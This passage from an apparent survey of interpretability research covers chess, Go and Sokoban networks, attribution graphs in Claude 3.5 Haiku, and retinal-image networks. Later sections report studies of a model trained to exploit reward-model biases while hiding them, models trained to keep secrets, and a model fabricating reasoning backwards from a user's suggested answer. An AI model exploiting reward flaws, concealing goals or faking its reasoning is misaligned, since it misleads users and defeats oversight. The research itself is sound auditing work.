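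The team then calculated which direction in the activations increases the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and steered the network the opposite way at layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best steering strength, the network newly solved 519 puzzles but no longer solved 129 others.

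This is good evidence that caution contributes to the override, but caution may contribute less than the result suggests. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so making the network bolder should help it solve many of them, whatever caused it to fail. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without it, where there was no earlier solution to recover.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training on the forgotten puzzles would have reinforced the network's wrong answers. They ran the search that produces Leela's training data on these puzzles, and on average the search spent 93.1% of its tries on the correct move. Training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. The positions probably never came up in training, and the network probably carried over a preference that works well in ordinary games. The full engine also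 recovers these moves when given enough search.

Finding an algorithm in a network therefore doesn't show that the algorithm determined the output. Someone who had traced the look-ahead in a forgotten puzzle could have named the winning move, shown that the network computed it, and still been wrong about which move the network would play. An explanation of a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would also need to cover whatever competed with the favoured line inside the network.

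### One checkmate, traced through every layer

The override can happen anywhere in the network, so it helps to trace all of it, not only the heads that carry look-ahead. Lin and colleagues did this for a newer Leela network, using their sparse replacements for its attention and MLP layers. For each candidate move, they keep the features that, when switched off, most affect the move's probability. These features and the links between them form a "reasoning pathway".

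In their main example, White can give checkmate at once with Qxh7+, a queen capture next to Black's king. The network gives this move only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to the pawn capture fxg7+ and 26.1% to Qxd7, another queen capture. Lin and colleagues changed particular features, and in one case the board itself, to find out why:

| Change | Probability of Qxh7+ |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features from carrying the bishop's influence from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
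| Push the same three features well below zero | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for "an enemy rook covers this square" from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Switch off the feature for "own pawn" on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |

When the queen lands on h7, the bishop on d3 protects it, and three attention features in layers 1, 7 and 8 carry this information. Removing the information has a modest effect, presumably because other features carry it as well. The drop to 0.7% shows that the output is sensitive to these directions, but the intervention pushes the features further than switching them off would, so it is weaker evidence about how the network normally works. The rook result is easier to interpret. A black rook on f7 covers g7 but not h7, and when the activations indicate that it covers h7 too, the network rates the checkmate much lower.

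The pawn on g2 seems unrelated to the checkmate, yet it keeps the network from choosing it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overrates defence. Switching off the pawn feature weakens a feature related to exchanging queens by 37%, which they take to mean that White's queen no longer looks protected and so needs to move. When they tested this by weakening the queen-exchange feature directly, the probability of Qxh7+ rose by 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 when they switched off the pawn feature. Their explanation may be partly right, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained.

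The names of the features are also approximate. Lin and colleagues scored their written rules by precision (how often the feature's activations fit the rule) and recall (how often the feature is active when the rule applies), with results such as these:

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| A square the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| The square where the network's top move lands | 99.2% | 78.7% |
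| A square an enemy rook covers along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook could give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A check that wins a rook or queen behind the king | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The rules fit pieces and their movements almost perfectly but fit tactics much less well. Low recall may only mean that a feature detects a narrower case than its rule describes, but the labels are still least exact for the features that would matter most in explaining a surprising move.

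Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways behind the network's top two moves in many positions. The 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by only about 7% on average, and by 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. The network seems to evaluate its candidates largely in parallel, which fits Cruz's results on alternative lines.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Researchers have a more complete account of planning in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets. It can't pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game for simulating future moves. Each has a recurrent network, which keeps a memory between steps that is arranged like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers.

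Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows, the readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had moved. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. They became more accurate when the team made the agent wait five steps before acting.

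To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to its memory to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. When they did this at the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random vectors. It pushed a box the long way in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random vectors.

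Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found they could read the plan in a similar agent without probes. Each of the agent's 96 channels holds one number per square, and the team identified 59 "path channels" that represent directions of movement. One might be active on every square from which a box will go right, for example. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

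The network's weights show how it builds a plan. Small filters pass an activation in a "right" channel to the next square on the right, which extends the route by one step, and similar filters extend routes backward from the targets. Other filters add turns. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, and the same filters carry these back along the route, erasing a dead end so that another route can replace it.

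Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to change what the agent could do. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and they reasoned that stronger extension filters would keep longer routes stable. After they multiplied the weights of those filters by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. One level is little evidence, but they used the account to choose which weights to change and in which direction, so the result partly meets the third test of recovery, predicting new cases. The account is still incomplete, since they could not label 21 of the channels. They found the same kinds of channels and filters in four other trained networks.

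### What has been traced in Go?

Move 37 was played in Go, and fewer researchers have traced the internals of Go networks. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied Leela Zero, an open replication of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. KataGo is probably stronger, but its inputs include facts such as whether a move catches the opponent in a ladder. Du wanted to see how a network computes such facts without being given them.

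In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a group with every move, and the defender has to keep extending it in a zigzag across the board. The group is captured at the edge unless a "ladder breaker", often a single defending stone, lies in its path. Du built 50 pairs of positions, each with one position that had a breaker and one that didn't. Leela Zero gave the ladder move a typical probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

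Patching one of the network's 256 channels in the first five layers accounted for 79.9% of this difference in log probability, enough to lower the move's probability from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7%. Information in this network can spread by at most two points per layer in each direction, and the first channel registered the breaker about as early as this allows. Du concluded that the network reads ladders with simple rules of thumb rather than by playing them out. Other channels looked as if they were playing out the ladder, but patching showed that they had no effect on the result.

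Even for this elementary tactic, the explanation is incomplete. When Du moved a stone to remove the ladder, the channel behaved almost identically, so it may detect breakers without detecting ladders. Ladders running in other directions seem to have their own channels. Du identified 154 components that help form the signal, but together they reproduced only 31.5% of the effect on the ladder move.

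A different finding from the same network did lead to a correct prediction. Du saw from the weights that the network uses the top edge of the board to store information about passing, with a smaller contribution from the third row from the bottom. So the network should be more likely to pass in a position with good moves in that row than in the same position rotated, although rotation makes no difference in Go. The probability of passing was two to three times as high in the unrotated position.

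Other researchers have looked for Go concepts instead of mechanisms. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used 10,000 annotated games to train linear probes on policy networks. Patterns on the board were generally easiest to read in early layers, and terms from the commentary in later ones. These results are evidence that the concepts are present in the networks, but not that the networks use them to choose moves.

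Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, tried to find shapes that KataGo's value network treats as units and that people could learn from. They remove stones from a position in every combination and record how the estimate changes. The interaction of a set of stones S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, |S| and |T| are the numbers of stones, and v(T) is the log odds of White winning when only the stones in T remain from those under study. Suppose v is 0 with neither of two stones, 0.3 with the first, 0.2 with the second and 1.1 with both. The interaction is 1.1 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.6, which is what the pair is worth beyond the stones' separate contributions. Zhou and colleagues also calculate a version for sets in which any one stone is enough.

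The number of combinations doubles with each added stone, so the researchers studied ten stones at a time, which requires 1,024 evaluations. A position typically had 100 to 250 notable interactions. They therefore looked for groups of stones that recur in many of these interactions, calculated each group's contribution, and showed the results to professional players.

Some results made sense to the professionals. For example, one white stone added little because the stones around it already served the same purpose. Other results confused them, as in one position where a group of three stones favoured White by 1.00, while another group that shared two of those stones favoured Black by 1.15.

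These shapes could be new Go knowledge or artefacts of the method. Boards with stones missing may be unlike any the network was trained on, and Zhou and colleagues had to correct for its odd estimates when one colour had many more stones. They also penalised complicated shapes to get simpler ones. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it doesn't show that KataGo represents any of these shapes internally. Zhou and colleagues also didn't report whether players who studied the shapes played better.

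More recent work on KataGo has used its internals without explaining them. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) feeds KataGo's activations to a language model, which learns to predict human players' moves. The largest version matched 48% of moves by intermediate players (ranked 5 kyu) and 50% by strong amateurs (5 dan). When it received KataGo's top moves as text instead, it matched 36% and 39%. The activations therefore provide useful information that a list of good moves leaves out, but the comparison doesn't show what that information is. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) also uses KataGo to study human play, but it relies on an output, KataGo's estimate of who will own each point, rather than its activations.

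### Has a trace explained a move that experts could not?

None of these studies has explained a move that human experts couldn't. They explain sacrifices that force checkmate, a queen that captures under a bishop's protection, routes around walls, and stones that break ladders. Players understood all of these long before anyone found them in a network. Lin and colleagues trace one harder sacrifice, and its pathway includes several considerations that a grandmaster might mention, but they note that the pathway doesn't explicitly encode the coordination of the knights on c3. The professionals who worked with Zhou and colleagues encountered something they couldn't explain, but the analysis couldn't explain it either.

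This results partly from how researchers choose their cases. Jenner and colleagues could patch the right square because the puzzle database included the winning line, and Lin and colleagues could check a feature because they could write its rule in ordinary chess terms.

Selecting positions would be the easiest part to adapt. Jenner and colleagues kept puzzles that a strong network solves and a weak one doesn't. Replacing the weak network with one that imitates people, such as the KataGo version trained to predict the moves of players at a given rank, would pick out good moves that humans are unlikely to find. Tracing those moves would be much harder. A shoulder hit like Move 37 doesn't force a reply that leads to a quick win, so there may be no single later move whose square researchers could patch. Its value may depend on a judgement about the whole board many moves later, further ahead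 than anyone has detected look-ahead in Leela.

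## What has been recovered from inside language models?

Leela always outputs a chess move, but a language model may have to add two numbers, finish a poem or suggest a diagnosis. This variety makes a language model much harder to explain fully. Its individual features are often easier to name, though, because researchers can read the text that activates them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, arrived at particular words. They used attribution graphs, replacing the model's MLP layers with a transcoder of 30 million features. They formed hypotheses from the graphs, then tested them on the model itself.

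### From a prompt to a graph

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graph. Researchers run the prompt through the model and record which transcoder features are active, typically about a hundred per token. The graph has a node for each active feature, each token in the prompt, each likely output, and each gap between the transcoder's output and that of the layer it imitates. They then calculate how strongly each node influences later ones. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so an algorithm removes the nodes and links that contribute least to the answer. The default settings keep about a tenth of the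 nodes, which still explain about 80% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

In the last step, researchers manually name the remaining features and merge those that play the same role, so that several features about Texas become one box.

The graph for the Dallas prompt contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin", and "Dallas" also linked directly to "Austin". To test the longer route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

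They used the same approach to test whether the model has separate mechanisms for each language. When it gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the core of the computation uses largely the same features. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in all three languages, though they had to activate the new features at six times their normal strength.

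Some of these tests are weaker than they look. The team's interventions hold the attention patterns fixed, and they also hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer agrees with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They chose the names and groupings before measuring those changes, so the tests check predictions, though modest ones.

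### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Language models produce text one token at a time, so the model could have improvised until the last word and then looked for a rhyme, which is what the researchers expected to find.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" were active there, and they activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable in the middle of the line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead.

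In another test, the team suppressed both candidate words and activated "green", a feature from a different poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line-break token. They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. It usually rewrote the whole line to lead up to that word. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it had originally written about a peaceful night, but with "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

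This is good evidence that the model uses the planned word. The planning resembles the look-ahead in Leela, where the square of a later move affects the choice of the current one. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, so it is less clear how often the model plans.

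### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". Only one of any ten consecutive numbers, such as 89 to 98, ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95.

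Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs the step in the middle, which works like an entry in an addition table. Each feature adds up what it receives from the two numbers and is active if the total is positive. Suppose one feature tried to detect every sum equal to 5 directly. Let u₁ and u₂ be what it receives when the first number is 1 or 2, and v₃ and v₄ what it receives when the second is 3 or 4. Then

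(u₁ + v₄) + (u₂ + v₃) = (u₁ + v₃) + (u₂ + v₄)

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must then also be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs and then grouping the pairs that have the same sum.

Interventions supported the separation of the two paths. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last digit but left the rough size almost intact, and the model answered 98. When the "ends in 9" features were reversed, it answered 91. The two-path account predicts which part of the answer will change, but not the new digit. Adding the other number's last digit to itself would explain the 8, since 9 + 9 = 18, but not the 1, since 6 + 6 = 12.

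When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same rough and exact paths as before.

The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in unexpected places. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where an interval that started at minute 6 would last about 39 minutes. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the account of addition is correct. The citation is a better test than another sum would have been, because nobody had labelled it as an arithmetic problem.

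Another trace showed the model working backwards from a suggested answer. The team asked it to help with a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had already got 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the team changed the suggested answer, the model's result consistently changed to match.

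### How often does tracing succeed?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal judgement by the people who built the method, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those, they say they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. In the cosine example, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to the suggested answer. In the French version of the "small" prompt, the graph leaves out a crucial step that works by changing where the model attends.

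### A helix or a bag of heuristics?

Other researchers have given different accounts of how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models, chiefly GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They describe each number a from 0 to 99 with nine values, namely a itself and its coordinates on four circles:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

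A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix. To add two numbers, the model would combine their angles, as Nanda and colleagues had proposed for modular addition in a small network. The angles for 36 + 59, as fractions of a full turn, are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total, ignoring full turns | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
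| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It is 95 or 195 |

The straight part of the helix can distinguish 95 from 195.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the description by activation patching. They inserted the activations for a number in one problem into another problem, which raised the score of the first problem's answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Inserting the nine-value description instead raised it by 7.21, so the description keeps most of what the model uses. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

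They could not explain how those middle layers combine two helices into one. They suspect the layers use the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. Researchers also dispute this step in the small networks. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

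In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J, along with three other models. They concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a simple rule, rather than with a single method. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron and others with unrelated rules each slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the most likely answer.

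They could assign at least one such rule to 91% of the most important neurons. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had at least as many relevant neurons as those it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

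The two accounts may largely describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could get that information from the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled thousands of GPT-J's neurons as combinations of waves. When these models replaced the neurons' real inputs, the network kept roughly 75% of its performance. Ameisen and colleagues say their features for Claude 3.5 Haiku broadly agree with the heuristics. Researchers still dispute whether the heuristics together form one algorithm. GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong, which is easier to explain with a collection of imperfect heuristics, though an algorithm running on noisy activations would also make mistakes.

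Human expectations may have influenced both descriptions. Nikankin and colleagues defined their rules by looking for patterns they could recognise, and Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because people count in base 10.

### A planted goal

Researchers can create a fairer test by planting something in a model and then trying to recover it, which is a version of Olah's "auditing game". In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents about a fictional study that listed biases in reward models (the programs that score a language model's answers during training). They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit listed biases that they had not trained it to exploit, such as reward models' supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

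Lindsey and colleagues examined this model with a new transcoder and found a feature that represented the biases in the study. In ordinary text, it was active almost only in discussions of the study or its biases. But it was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the conversational format from the same prompts, it was active in only one. The model seems to have attached the goal to its role as an assistant.

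Suppressing this feature and several related ones made the behaviour much rarer. In one example, the probability of an extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. In another, the model listed some law schools and then usually changed the subject, telling the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. These rates fell to 6% and 0%.

In a third example, the researchers asked for the best ingredient in a soup, and the model answered "Chocolate", which fits another bias on the list. This answer came mostly from general recipe features, probably because training had directly rewarded adding chocolate to recipes. The planted goal's features contributed only weakly, but suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables".

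Lindsey and colleagues knew the goal before they started. Their results show how a known goal affects the model's answers, but not whether someone without that knowledge would have noticed the feature or understood its importance.

### Secret words and hidden facts

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared ways of recovering knowledge that a model uses but doesn't disclose. They trained three kinds of model. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second answers as though the user were a woman, or a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. The third follows an instruction given in a simple code without revealing it. A smaller language model then has to guess the secret, with or without help from one of the recovery methods.

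The methods that read the model's internals included the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. The others used only text. In the simplest, prefilling, researchers write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. In a variant, the model continues the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply.

Prefilling and its variant worked best, leading to the right guess more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the coded instruction. Reading the models' internals also helped the guesser with both, but less. When the researchers applied the same tools to the original models, which had not learned the secrets, the results were usually unhelpful or misleading. This suggests the useful information came from the secrets themselves.

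Nearly every method failed to recover the secret word when the researchers demanded it directly. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a demand without retrieving the word, so the activations may contain little trace of it. Prefilling worked better when they asked for the word in another language, because training had mainly suppressed the English word.

In an earlier draft, methods that read the internals looked much better on the secret word. The team had trained those models almost entirely on conversations about their secrets, which left unusually strong traces in the activations. When they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, the advantage disappeared. Tests with planted knowledge can therefore greatly exaggerate how well a method works on knowledge from ordinary training.

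These results don't show that prompting is better in general, because the secret-keeping models were simple and a model might learn to resist prefilling while still representing its secret. Still, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough to deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Anyone who claims that reading internals is necessary should at least show that simple prompting fails.

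### Models trained to answer questions about activations

All the methods above require someone to interpret features, tokens or graphs. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They put placeholder tokens in its prompt, followed by a question, and add the activations at those tokens:

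h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the vector the oracle has already computed at the placeholder, v is the activation vector under study, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 2), the lengths are 5 and 2, so v is rescaled to (0, 5) and the oracle receives (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The scaling keeps large activations from dominating the sum and small ones from having no effect.

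Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took about ten hours on a single H100 chip.

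The oracles were not trained on activations from secret-keeping models, but they beat the best earlier methods for reading internals on all three kinds. The gap was largest for secret words, where the oracles were 21% accurate and the best earlier method was 4% accurate. The oracles did at least as well as the best text-only method on two of the three kinds. In a fourth test, they received the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. They could often identify the subject of that training, such as risky financial advice, but did no better than an existing method.

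An oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text, which is called text inversion. To rule this out, the team trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name, so the facts were in the model's weights but not in the text. For the open models, the oracle answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. The oracle did recover some of the facts, but the models themselves answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when asked directly.

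The oracles also often answer when they lack the information to do so, and they give no reasons that a researcher could check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate, and identifies problems in two of their three kinds of training data. It proposes better conversations, stronger signals at the placeholders, and activations from several layers at once.

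Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to make the answers easier to check. They divide the work between an encoder, which reads the activations, and a decoder, which answers the question. The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts but can pass on only the 16 strongest for each token:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

Because the encoder does not receive the question, it has to learn concepts that are useful for many questions. The decoder receives only a′, not the original activations a, so researchers can inspect the few concepts that an answer could have depended on.

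The encoder and decoder train mainly on web text. The model under study receives 32 tokens, the encoder processes the model's activations from the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. Huang and colleagues then train the decoder to answer questions about the model's assumptions about its user. On gender and age, which they left out of this training, the decoder did about as well as one that received the full activations.

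The decoders can reportedly also reveal when a model has used a hint that it doesn't mention even when prompted. In one case, a model refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety, while the decoder's output gave legal liability as the reason. Concepts related to liability were active in the model, which makes the decoder's answer plausible, but showing that they caused the refusal would require intervening on them.

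The concepts' labels also need checking. When a model assumed that its user was male, the relevant concepts included one labelled as the name "Jeff" and another as the name "Luis". A reader has to guess from these labels that both concepts have something to do with men.

### Does searching a database work as well?

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) asked whether these trained readers find anything that a search through examples would miss. Their system, HARP, has a database of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, with each activation stored alongside its surrounding text. Given a new activation, a language model retrieves similar ones and reads the passages they came from. If many of the passages are about music, it averages their activations to make a concept vector for music, removes that direction from the original activation, and searches again with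 what remains. HARP needs no training beyond that of the language model running the search.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-9B. They measured concept detection by how often a method scored a text with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is higher for text that is fluent, relevant and about the intended concept.

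| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept, all texts | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detecting a concept among closely related texts | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering | 0.20 | – | 0.02 |
| Secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| User's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

HARP also named more of a passage's main topics than either of the others. The oracle was better at recovering secret words, although the paper's summary says that HARP outperformed it on recovering secrets. The oracle's 80% isn't comparable with the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported, because Balasubramanian and Feizi used different prompts and a single activation from the start of the model's reply, and they accepted related words, such as "music" for "song".

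They infer that trained readers "do not yet extract insights beyond their training data". On this view, a sparse autoencoder or an oracle is a compressed database that has lost some of its contents. Their best evidence is that HARP needed only one search to recover most secret words.

The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Two methods can give the same answer for different reasons, and nobody showed that the oracle works by recalling similar examples. Some comparisons also gave HARP an advantage. When detecting a concept, it scored every token and used the highest score, while the oracle received only an average over the whole text. HARP did badly on summaries of legislation because its database contained few legal documents, so the researchers added some. They present this flexibility as a strength, and it is one, but the other methods received no additional legal material.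 The tasks may also be too easy to reveal what training adds. Balasubramanian and Feizi call for harder ones and describe their results as a lower limit on what retrieval can do.

A search like this would have particular trouble with an idea that people don't have. It explains an activation by finding texts with similar activations, so it depends on someone having written about something close to the idea. It also examines one activation at a time with simple linear operations, so it would miss a calculation spread over several layers. Oracles could in principle go further, but most of their training also rewards them for describing or predicting human text. Neither method has yet recovered from a language model an idea that the researchers didn't already know.

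## Has new science been recovered from networks trained on data?

Language models learn from text, so someone has usually already put what they learn into words, but a network trained on photographs or measurements can pick up patterns that nobody has described. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a network at Google on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They reported that the network could tell a man's retina from a woman's, which eye doctors can't do.

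The team mainly wanted to estimate risk factors for heart disease, such as age and blood pressure, using photographs from 284,335 patients. The network also predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97, meaning it had a 97% chance of giving a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

### What differs between men's and women's retinas?

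Poplin and colleagues made attention maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a prediction. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels. They show where the sexes may differ but not how. The team also made the maps with smaller, weaker networks trained for this purpose, so the main network may rely on other regions. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) found that a later network predicted sex correctly for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease of the fovea, the spot responsible for sharp central vision. The fovea therefore probably influences the prediction too.

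Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, looked for specific features. They trained their own network and used a program to alter photographs until the network rated them as more "male" or more "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs stood out more. The team used these impressions and a set of attention maps to write 14 hypotheses they could test by measurement, including one that men's vessels have more branches.

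They tested the hypotheses on 100 new photographs and counted nine significant differences. (Their results contain a tenth, which they did not retest.) Five of the nine held up in another 400 photographs. The effect sizes below are the difference between the averages for men and women, divided by the typical spread within each sex:

| Hypothesis | Effect in 100 images | Effect in 400 images | Confirmed? |
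|---|---|---|---|
| Men's vessels have more branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| They have more branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Their total length is greater | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| They cover more of the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| The area around men's optic discs is darker | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Men's optic discs are larger | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Men's vessels cover more of the whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

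All the effects shrank, which is expected when researchers keep only the differences that stand out in a small sample. The confirmed differences are also small. If branch counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man has more branches than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time.

Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach what they had found to 26 ophthalmologists, who saw a man's and a woman's retina side by side and had to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time before training and 65.9% after about 15 minutes of training. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved just as much. Because the task used pairs, these scores can be compared directly with an AUC. The team's own network, trained on far fewer photographs than Google's, had an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. After training, people came close to that network's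 performance but remained far below the AUC of 0.97 that Google's network achieved.

This is better evidence of teaching than the chess grandmasters provided, because there were more learners and the answers were facts about patients rather than a program's preferences. But the training included 50 practice pairs with feedback, and no group received only the practice, so some of the improvement may have come from the examples rather than the described features. The evidence that the network uses these features is indirect. Adding vessel-like tubes to the photographs raised its "male" score, but the program that added them also changed much else in the images.

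Most of what Google's network detects is still unexplained. Ipek Oruç, the senior researcher on the study, said in VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) that there must be more differences to find. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) started instead from measurements that eye doctors already use. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* combines 42 of them, including colours, vessel angles and the shape of the optic disc. Women tend to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener area around the disc. The combination scores 80.4%, apparently also an AUC. Yamashita and colleagues still describe the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

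### From a network to a formula

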